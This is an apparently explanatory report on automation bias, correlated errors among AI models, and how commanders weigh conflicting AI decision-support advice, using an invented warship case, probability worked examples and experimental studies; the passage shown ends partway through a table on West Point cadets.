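# Automation bias and conflicting AI advice in military command

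## How commanders use AI advice, and how it can go wrong

A military decision-support system is software that gives people assessments, forecasts or recommended actions but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used computer models of weapons, weather and campaigns for decades. Newer systems use machine learning and, increasingly, large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and produce text, such as the models behind chatbots. A commander may have several of these systems, and their advice sometimes conflicts.

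In an invented case, a warship is patrolling a strait during a crisis when its radar detects an unidentified aircraft 90 kilometres away, closing at 15 kilometres a minute. The staff believes the aircraft could launch a missile from 30 kilometres, so the captain has four minutes to decide what to do. One AI system combines radar with intercepted signals and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. Another checks civil flight plans, finds an airliner that is late and off its route, and puts the chance at 20 per cent. A planning tool ranks firing within two minutes first among the captain's options, because a later shot would leave no time for a second one.

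If the captain fires and the aircraft is an airliner, everyone on board dies, but if it is an attacker and the captain holds fire, the ship may be lost. The captain has limited time to compare the screens and decide.

### What the systems produce

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of AI that governments and vendors propose into three categories. Situational awareness covers maps of friendly and enemy forces and alerts about odd ship movements. Planning and execution covers the choice of targets, the pairing of targets with weapons, and courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. Prediction covers early warning of an attack and the odds that a plan will succeed. Products on sale often fit more than one category. Distinguishing prediction from the other uses still matters, because physics cannot determine what an enemy general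 will do the way it determines where a ballistic missile will land. Some of that uncertainty will remain however much data a system takes in.

The form of the output varies as much as its subject. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written with the Brazilian armed forces in mind, describes a tool much like the first one on the invented warship. It correlates radar detections, signal intercepts and intelligence reports, then shows the operator a probability, a severity and the chain of evidence behind them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through an example in which analysts instead receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians.

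AI systems can also draft plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action for a staff to work on. The design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) also runs each candidate plan through a simulated battle, then compares the plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The commander then receives a recommendation based on a simulation, which is itself based on an assessment of where the enemy is. An error in that assessment carries through to the recommendation, and the commander's screen may give no sign of it.

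These outputs enter the chain of command at every level. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives examples by rank. An air defender sees airborne objects that might be threats and the units able to intercept them. An officer who directs artillery for a corps sees likely threats in order of priority and suggestions for who should engage them. A combatant commander, who runs American operations across a whole region, sees unusual enemy behaviour, an estimate of the risk and ideas for deterring it. The air defender on the ship may see three conflicting displays directly. A regional commander more often gets a briefing, and won't learn that the systems disagreed if a staff officer has already picked one system's answer and dropped the rest.

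The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's leadership has ordered that it become a permanent programme. Ukraine's counterpart is Delta, which the group Aerorozvidka first developed in 2015. It combines drone video, satellite feeds, sensor data and front-line reports into one shared picture, and by August 2025 it had reached every level of the country's defence forces (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Delta is also used for planning and for managing combat missions, according to *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). Both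 systems have seen heavy use in war, as have Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

It is unclear whether commanders will continue to have several systems. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis tools (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe numerous American units acquiring and trying out their own systems. Allies also bring theirs. And one platform can host many models, so even if platforms merge, the models behind a single screen may still disagree.

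### Following advice and rejecting it

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the captain fires on an airliner because the first system gave 70 per cent. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when nobody looks at the radar plot and an attacker arrives unnoticed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that in severe cases people side with the system even when contradictory evidence is in front of them. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on cockpit-style tasks, defines a commission error as following a directive without checking it against other available information, or despite what that information indicates.

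The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is good enough to use. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which is about civilian forecasting. A captain would show algorithm aversion by ignoring an identification tool that outperforms every officer aboard after seeing it once mistake a helicopter for a jet.

Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means following advice in proportion to how likely it is to be right. A grid shows the possible outcomes of a single decision.

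| | Commander follows the advice | Commander rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Mistaken rejection (a habit of this is algorithm aversion) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error (a habit of this suggests automation bias) | Correct override |

An omission error belongs in the lower left cell if a machine's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong. Researchers have not settled on names for the cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, calls the commission error "detrimental adherence" and the mistaken rejection "detrimental override."

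The grid sorts decisions by outcome, which is not enough to show whether a commander's reliance was calibrated. Suppose an identification system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the captain has no other information. Following it every time produces 10 errors. Overruling it in 10 cases picked at random produces 18 on average, because the captain rejects nine correct answers and still follows nine wrong ones. Always following the system is therefore the best the captain can do, even though it leads to 10 commission errors. A commission error is evidence of automation bias only when the commander had some way to tell that the particular advice was worse than usual.

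In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) favour a definition of appropriate reliance based on the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They also distinguish reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. An officer may distrust a system but follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else. Surveys of how much officers trust AI are therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

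A captain who already intended to fire before a system recommended it has not followed the system's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accounts for this by starting with the user's initial decision and checking whether the advice changed it. Experiments can collect that initial decision, but records of real operations seldom include it. An investigator who knows only that the system labelled a target hostile and the crew fired cannot tell whether the advice led the crew to fire.

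### Why systems disagree

AI advice conflicts when two or more systems give incompatible assessments, forecasts or recommendations on the same decision. The causes are usually more ordinary than a broken system, and they arise at different steps between the sensor and the screen.

The first reason AI systems give conflicting advice is that they have different data. On the warship, one system takes in intercepted signals and the other takes in flight plans, so each lacks the most useful information the other has. Even systems that nominally share a source may hold different copies of it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe American target lists kept in spreadsheets and slides, with versions at different commands that staffs find notoriously hard to keep consistent. Tools that read different versions of the same list will give different answers, even if each reads its own version correctly.

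AI systems can also give conflicting advice because they were trained on different data. A model learns patterns from past cases and tends to fail when new cases differ from them. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that recognises flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but might do poorly over Germany or Russia. A threat model that learned from one navy's exercises and another that learned from a different sea will treat an odd flight path differently. Even models with similar overall accuracy can make conflicting predictions on the same input, which *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity. According to *WARBENCH* (2026), language models tend to resolve contradictory intelligence by arbitrarily picking one report to follow, so two models may follow different reports.

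Two tools can appear to disagree only because their alarms are set at different thresholds. Suppose both calculate a 40 per cent chance that the track is hostile, but one sounds an alarm at 30 per cent and the other at 60. The captain sees a red warning on one screen and nothing on the other. People choose these thresholds. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

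AI tools also differ in their objectives. The ship's planning tool ranks options by the ship's chance of survival. A tool that also counted the lives on a possible airliner would rank them differently given the same facts. Developers sometimes build in an objective they did not intend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. *The Prompt War* (2025) reports that language models advising on military intervention differ in how they weigh humanitarian, economic and military costs.

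Last, systems refresh at different times. The aircraft covers 15 kilometres a minute, so a picture that is ninety seconds old places it more than 20 kilometres from its current position. If the pilot has since turned away, the newer display shows the aircraft leaving while the older one still shows it on an attack run.

The remedy depends on which of these causes the conflict. Updating the older picture resolves a conflict over timing. Displaying the underlying probabilities reveals a difference in thresholds. Pooling the inputs helps with differences in data, if time and classification rules permit. Differences in training are harder to resolve, because nobody aboard can inspect what a model learned. A technical fix can't resolve a difference in objectives, because someone has to choose between protecting the ship and sparing a possible airliner.

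### Facts, probabilities and what to do

A conflict over facts concerns something that is already true or false. For example, one system may report that an aircraft's transponder is transmitting while another reports that it is silent. They can't both be right about the same moment, and an operator may be able to check which is wrong.

The estimates of 70 and 20 per cent conflict over a probability, so checking helps less. The aircraft will turn out to be hostile or not, and either outcome is compatible with both figures. Both may even be sound, if each fairly reflects the data its system had. The captain then faces probabilistic ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. A single forecast given as a range, such as 20 to 70 per cent, also creates this ambiguity.

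Systems can also agree on every fact and probability and still recommend opposite actions. This conflict over what to do comes from different objectives, which set each system's action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected harm than not acting. A tool that ranks the loss of the ship as by far the worst outcome has a low threshold for firing, while one that weights shooting down an airliner heavily has a high one. The threshold also shows when a conflict over probabilities can be ignored. If the captain should fire only above 80 per cent, estimates of 70 and 20 per cent both mean "do not fire yet", and deciding which is correct wastes time. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the first estimate supports firing and the second does not.

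### Misplaced deference and stalled decisions

One fear is misplaced deference, where commanders follow a machine's recommendation despite having reason to doubt it. Algorithmic consensus, which is agreement among several models that the user takes as a sign that they are right, could make this worse. The other fear is that conflicting advice will paralyse commanders, and that the captain will still be weighing 70 against 20 when the missile is launched.

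Conflicting AI advice might make a commander freeze, or the commander might obey the first system to give advice. The obvious remedies for these two problems conflict. A single recommendation would relieve a stall but invite deference, while showing every dissenting model might do the reverse. A commander might also discard all the advice and follow a first instinct, which would be quick but might ignore the one system that was right. The claim that conflicting AI advice freezes command decisions is plausible but still a hypothesis, since disagreement between systems does not have to produce that result.

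Testing it requires a clear definition of freezing. A decision has stalled when it is put off past the point where more time or information is worth the delay, so a slow decision is not necessarily a stalled one. In the first minute, it makes sense for the captain to hold fire and radio the aircraft on the emergency frequency. The call takes perhaps forty seconds, a reply could change the decision, and there is still time to act on it. A captain who fired without calling would have decided too fast. In the last half-minute, asking the same three systems to run again on the same data would be stalling, because it can change very little and may use up the only chance to respond. Probability theory offers a formal test of when waiting is worthwhile, based on whether new information can arrive in time, whether it could change the choice, and how much harm the delay could do.

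Delay carries risks, but acting quickly is not always better. In the targeting example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, fresh intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, and the weapon available immediately has a larger blast radius than the one in the original plan. Striking now puts more civilians at risk, while waiting for the planned weapon risks letting the target escape. An officer who waits may have weighed both risks and accepted the possible escape. Holding fire can also be a deliberate decision, made early and kept to, even though a log of the event would show only minutes passing without a shot. An observer needs to know what the commander was waiting for before calling the delay a stall.

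## What agreement and disagreement between models are worth as evidence

When several systems agree, how much a commander should conclude depends on how accurate each system is, how likely the event was to begin with, and how often the systems make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are the hardest to see, because the commander sees the same agreement whether the systems are all right or all wrong.

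### Three warning systems

Suppose a headquarters has three warning systems and, before checking them, puts the chance that an attack is under way at 10 per cent. Each system warns in 90 per cent of real attacks (its detection rate) and in 10 per cent of cases where there is no attack (its false-alarm rate).

In 1,000 situations like this one, 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless. A single system that is 90 per cent accurate in both groups warns in 90 of the attacks and in 90 of the harmless cases. Only half its warnings are right, because there are so many more harmless cases to misjudge.

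The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 per cent chance of an attack means odds of 1 to 9. A warning is nine times as likely when there is an attack as when there isn't, so it multiplies the odds by nine, and silence divides them by nine. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The headquarters can apply it once for each system if the systems err independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

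| Reports | Odds of attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One warning | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent warnings | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent warnings | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Three warnings that repeat one source | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent warnings and one silence | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If a single warning puts the probability of an attack at 50 per cent, three warnings that repeat one source leave it at 50 per cent. A two-to-one split among independent systems gives the same figure, because the silent system cancels one of the warnings. An officer may therefore have no more reason to believe in an attack when all three systems warn of one than when only two do.

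Three independent systems of this quality will disagree in 27 per cent of cases, whether or not there is an attack. If systems with this record almost never disagree, they probably share a source.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose that a missed attack causes 1 unit of harm, a strike launched in error causes 4, and a correct decision causes none. If the chance of attack is p, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − p) from striking and p from holding fire. The two are equal when p is 80 per cent, which is the action threshold. Three independent warnings put the chance of attack well above the threshold. A two-to-one split leaves it below, as do three warnings from one source. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so it would fall to 50 per cent if a missed attack were as bad as a mistaken strike.

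When the chance of attack is 50 per cent, the headquarters should hold fire, because the expected loss is 0.50, against 2.00 for striking. Suppose another independent system, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, could report soon. Half the time it will warn, which raises the chance of attack to 90 per cent. The headquarters then strikes, with an expected loss of 0.40. The other half of the time it will stay silent, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, and the headquarters holds fire, with an expected loss of 0.10. The average is 0.25, half the original loss. Waiting for the report is therefore rational if the delay adds less than 0.25 to the expected loss, and is stalling if it adds more.

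Waiting for the new reading has two drawbacks. A late strike achieves less, and the staff may neglect other work in the meantime. Failing to stop an attack during the wait is not a further drawback, because without the reading the headquarters would hold fire anyway. If a strike after the wait prevents only half the harm of a real attack, striking at a 90 per cent probability of attack has an expected loss of 0.85, barely better than the 0.90 for holding fire. The value of the reading then drops from 0.25 to 0.025.

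Even an accurate reading is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. After three independent warnings, a silence from a fourth system would only lower the chance from 98.8 to 90 per cent, and the headquarters would strike either way. Before any system has reported, a single reading is also worth nothing, because a warning would raise the chance only to 50 per cent, which is too low for a strike. Two readings together are worth 0.045, because two warnings would raise the chance to 90 per cent, so a staff that valued each reading separately would never take the first one.

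Running a language model again on the same data can add a little information, because its answers vary from run to run. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which answered each hard science or mathematics question 50 times. The rank correlation between a model's consistency and the correctness of its most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the largest model gave the same answer to a science question at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. GPT-4.1 is old, so the 48 per cent figure may not hold for current models, but a smaller check on newer Claude models found the same overconfidence.

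### Majorities and the effective number of advisers

Much of the faith in panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group vote on a yes-or-no question, err independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. With advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. If each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right, adding advisers makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time.

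A majority verdict can be right very often and still be a poor reason to strike. In this example, the majority of the three warning systems is right in 97 per cent of cases, but when it indicates an attack, the probability of one is only 79 per cent, just under the action threshold. That figure combines unanimous warnings, where the probability is 98.8 per cent, with two-to-one votes for an attack, where it is 50 per cent. A display that shows only the verdict hides the vote count, which here determines whether the threshold is met.

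Condorcet's theorem also needs independence. The usual measure of how far errors depart from it is their correlation, r, which is 0 when one adviser's errors are no guide to another's and 1 when both are wrong in exactly the same cases. With n advisers, the effective number of advisers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five advisers whose votes correlate at r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Averaging n independent votes divides their variance, a measure of random scatter, by n. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, so the effective number of advisers is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This number cannot exceed 1/r however many advisers join, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand count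 as fewer than two. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for accuracy. If errors stay correlated, a majority vote's error rate cannot fall below a certain minimum, however many models vote.

For a pair of systems, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong at once. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, it is

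p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two of the warning systems each have a 10 per cent false-alarm rate and are independent, both will raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.25, this rises to 3.25 per cent. If their detections are equally correlated, the chance of an attack when both systems warn of one is 74 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the systems are independent.

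This affects how long a commander should wait. A headquarters with one warning, at 50 per cent, gains 0.25 from an independent second reading. With r = 0.25 it gains nothing, because even a second warning would leave the chance below 80 per cent. In this example, the same is true for any r above about 0.14. A commander may therefore be right to wait for a different kind of sensor even when a second model that reads the same feed is not worth waiting for.

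Correlations between pairs do not determine how often all advisers fail together. Suppose three systems are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they were fully independent, all three would be wrong in 12.5 per cent of cases, but with the same pairwise correlations the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and compares actual with predicted joint failures for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. But it suggests that the effective number can make a large panel look safer than it is.

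### How often language models share mistakes

The measured correlations come from civilian tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the larger one, run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

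When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

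These results matter for questions with many possible answers, such as which group launched a drone. A yes-or-no warning has only one wrong answer, so it matters more how often models are wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

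Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on such tasks. The comparison favours people, though, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports that three models diagnosing pupils' mistakes in mathematics agreed with one another more than with human experts, but this is a reason to distrust consensus only if the experts were right.

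Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

The 0.77 figure does not belong in the warning example. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Even excellent forecasters would share some error by this measure, because the same events would surprise them. The direction of the errors is more informative. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, and in a warning system that bias would produce shared false alarms.

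Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The models' average errors on each item correlated with one another at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme items counted for less. Repeated runs of one model scattered independently around that model's average, so averaging more runs removed the scatter but not the shared error.

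Using models from different developers seems to make their errors only slightly more independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, on true-or-false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. These pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, against 9.8 per cent for pairs within a family, and with another type of classifier they did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The improvement is small because joint error depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

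A command often learns the truth late or never, which makes shared errors hard to count. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that works without knowing the truth. A tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that a launcher has moved since noon and that it has not. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. The check misses the more dangerous case, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

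*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such correlations need not mean the models share a flaw, because two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will have correlated errors anyway. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 leaderboard study. When the team adjusted for question difficulty on the same leaderboards, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

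That correction can also hide real similarity between models, because it infers how hard a question is from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI models alone, the models looked independent. The correction would have treated a blind spot they all shared as a hard question. The correlation reappeared when the team added models from other companies. They could not determine whether the leaderboard models were really independent or so similar that the method could not detect it.

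If three systems tend to fail together under heavy jamming, their agreement in those conditions is weak evidence, whether the cause is shared training or a bad signal. An officer who can see that there is no jamming has good reason to trust their agreement more. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because a differently trained model might correct a flaw from shared training but cannot recover information that the sensor never captured.

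### Whether shared models narrow what a command can notice

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that common AI architectures reduce the variety of thinking a command needs to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. Gradient Institute argues more broadly that AI agents built on the same or similar models tend to share blind spots as well as abilities, so their agreement on an answer may be weak evidence that it is correct.

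The danger is greatest for omission errors. Three independent warning systems would all miss one attack in 1,000, but three that share a model and a data feed would all miss one in ten. When none of them gives a warning, the screens look the same in both cases, but the chance of attack is 0.015 per cent with independent systems and 1.2 per cent with a shared source, about 80 times higher.

A detection rate of 90 per cent is an average over past cases, but an enemy does not choose its attacks at random from those cases. A decoy that fools one model may fool every tool built on it. Correlations measured on ordinary test questions could therefore understate how often military systems would fail together against a capable opponent.

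Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander, writes that AI tuned for efficiency can push material into annexes that never reach decision-makers. Srivatsan wants systems to be designed with surprise in mind and to reward dissent, and cites the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran as evidence, but one war cannot show that a more varied set of models would have detected more.

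Human judgement may not catch the errors that models share. Spiro found that Metaculus forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's release varied by subject in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five subject categories. Spiro attributes this to the models learning human biases from their training data. If so, an officer who finds a model's answer plausible may be making the same mistake.

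Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, answer similar worries about hiring software. They accept that several equally accurate algorithms together provide more information than one. But they argue that separate judges, human or machine, make correlated errors too, so a comparison with fully independent advisers is unrealistic. A single system can also pool many estimates. In their simulations, firms that all used the average of every firm's estimate hired better candidates than firms that each used their own. Both groups did better than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm.

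The military equivalent would be one display that combines separate sensors and models. It would keep the benefit only if these inputs stayed separate until then, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical even in hiring. They also expect competition to reward firms that find new information. A military command has no such market to correct it, and the enemy gains from whatever the command overlooks.

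Agreement between models that are only partly independent is still evidence. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, and when at least one dissented, the majority was right 63.1 per cent of the time. Fully independent models would have been right on nearly every unanimous item, but a user who ignored unanimity would still lose useful information. In the warning example, suppose the three systems' errors correlate at Kohli's figure of 0.39 because all three sometimes draw on one source. The chance of attack is then 69 per cent after three warnings, compared with 50 per cent after one, but this is still too low to justify a strike.

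Some panels of models gain from variety. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, but the study had only 31 questions and could have missed a sizeable difference. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 ranked third for accuracy on its own but was the hardest to replace in the best panel, because its forecasts differed most from the rest.

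*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares panels chosen for diversity with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100. They also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. A command that picked its models this way might get fewer shared false alarms but more split panels, and it would benefit only if its commanders handled those splits well.

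## Experiments with a single AI adviser

How people treat conflicting AI advisers depends partly on how they treat one. In a typical experiment, participants do a task with a machine's help, and researchers make some of its advice wrong and count how often participants follow the wrong advice. The researchers know the right answer in every trial, which investigators of a real strike often do not. For decades the participants were mostly civilians, and this older work suggests that people trust machines too much. Experiments on soldiers and officer cadets are recent, and some suggest that soldiers trust machines too little.

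### From cockpits to command posts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, so a student who kept reading them could have caught each of the computer's mistakes.

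Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students who had a computer to advise them had far lower response rates than students who relied on instruments alone. They made omission errors when the computer gave no prompt and commission errors when its recommendations contradicted the instruments. The students had the correct information in front of them throughout, so these errors are good evidence of automation bias. However, they lacked the training of a pilot or a radar operator.

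The engineer Mary Cummings raised the same concern about software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she warned that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once a computer has given an answer, and that time pressure can make this worse.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested 18 people on a targeting simulation with four kinds of automated support. One kind only organised the information, and the other three recommended decisions. When the automation was right, participants decided faster than they did without it. When generally reliable automation failed, accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With less reliable automation,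 failures reduced accuracy in both cases.

Eighteen people is a very small sample, but other research also links a machine's record to its users' mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids of constant high accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied. A highly accurate aid can still be the better choice, because its users may make fewer errors in total. For example, a user who never checks a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases makes one error, while a user who catches 80 of another system's 100 mistakes in the same number of cases still makes 20.

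### An aircraft test in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

Participants began with five practice aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then moved on to ten test aircraft, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The instructions said either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still undergoing them.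 Horowitz and Kahn randomized the type of adviser, its description and whether its advice was correct, so the advice was wrong about half the time. In about one in nine trials, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched answers after advice. They compared this with an index of each person's AI background, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, people with the least background switched in 20 per cent of trials. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, people who know the least about AI distrust it, those who know a little rely on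 it too much, and those who know more can judge when to use it.

The 16 per cent figure deserves little weight. It comes from a fitted curve, and the published coefficients give that figure only at an index score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9. At 0.9 they give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Few respondents scored near the top, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The raw averages also fall after the peak, so the bend in the curve is probably real, but the evidence that experts rely on AI less than novices do is weak.

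Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because people should change a wrong answer after good advice. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring calibrated reliance in a separate analysis of people who did badly during practice. Among changes of answer that either corrected a mistake or introduced one, the share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. In this group, people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at judging when to follow the advice.

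Skill at the task also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with perfect practice scores switched 18 per cent of the time. The perfect scorers switched in about 20 per cent of trials when the algorithm was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24 per cent of the time whatever their practice score. Confidence in their own ability seems to have made people discount the AI's advice more than the analyst's.

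### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a small bonus mark for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The analysis of right and wrong decisions used only the easier aircraft, because in the harder trials a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check.

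| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows measure the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and a commission error was impossible. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only the trials with wrong advice should roughly double both rates, to 7.8 and 18 per cent.

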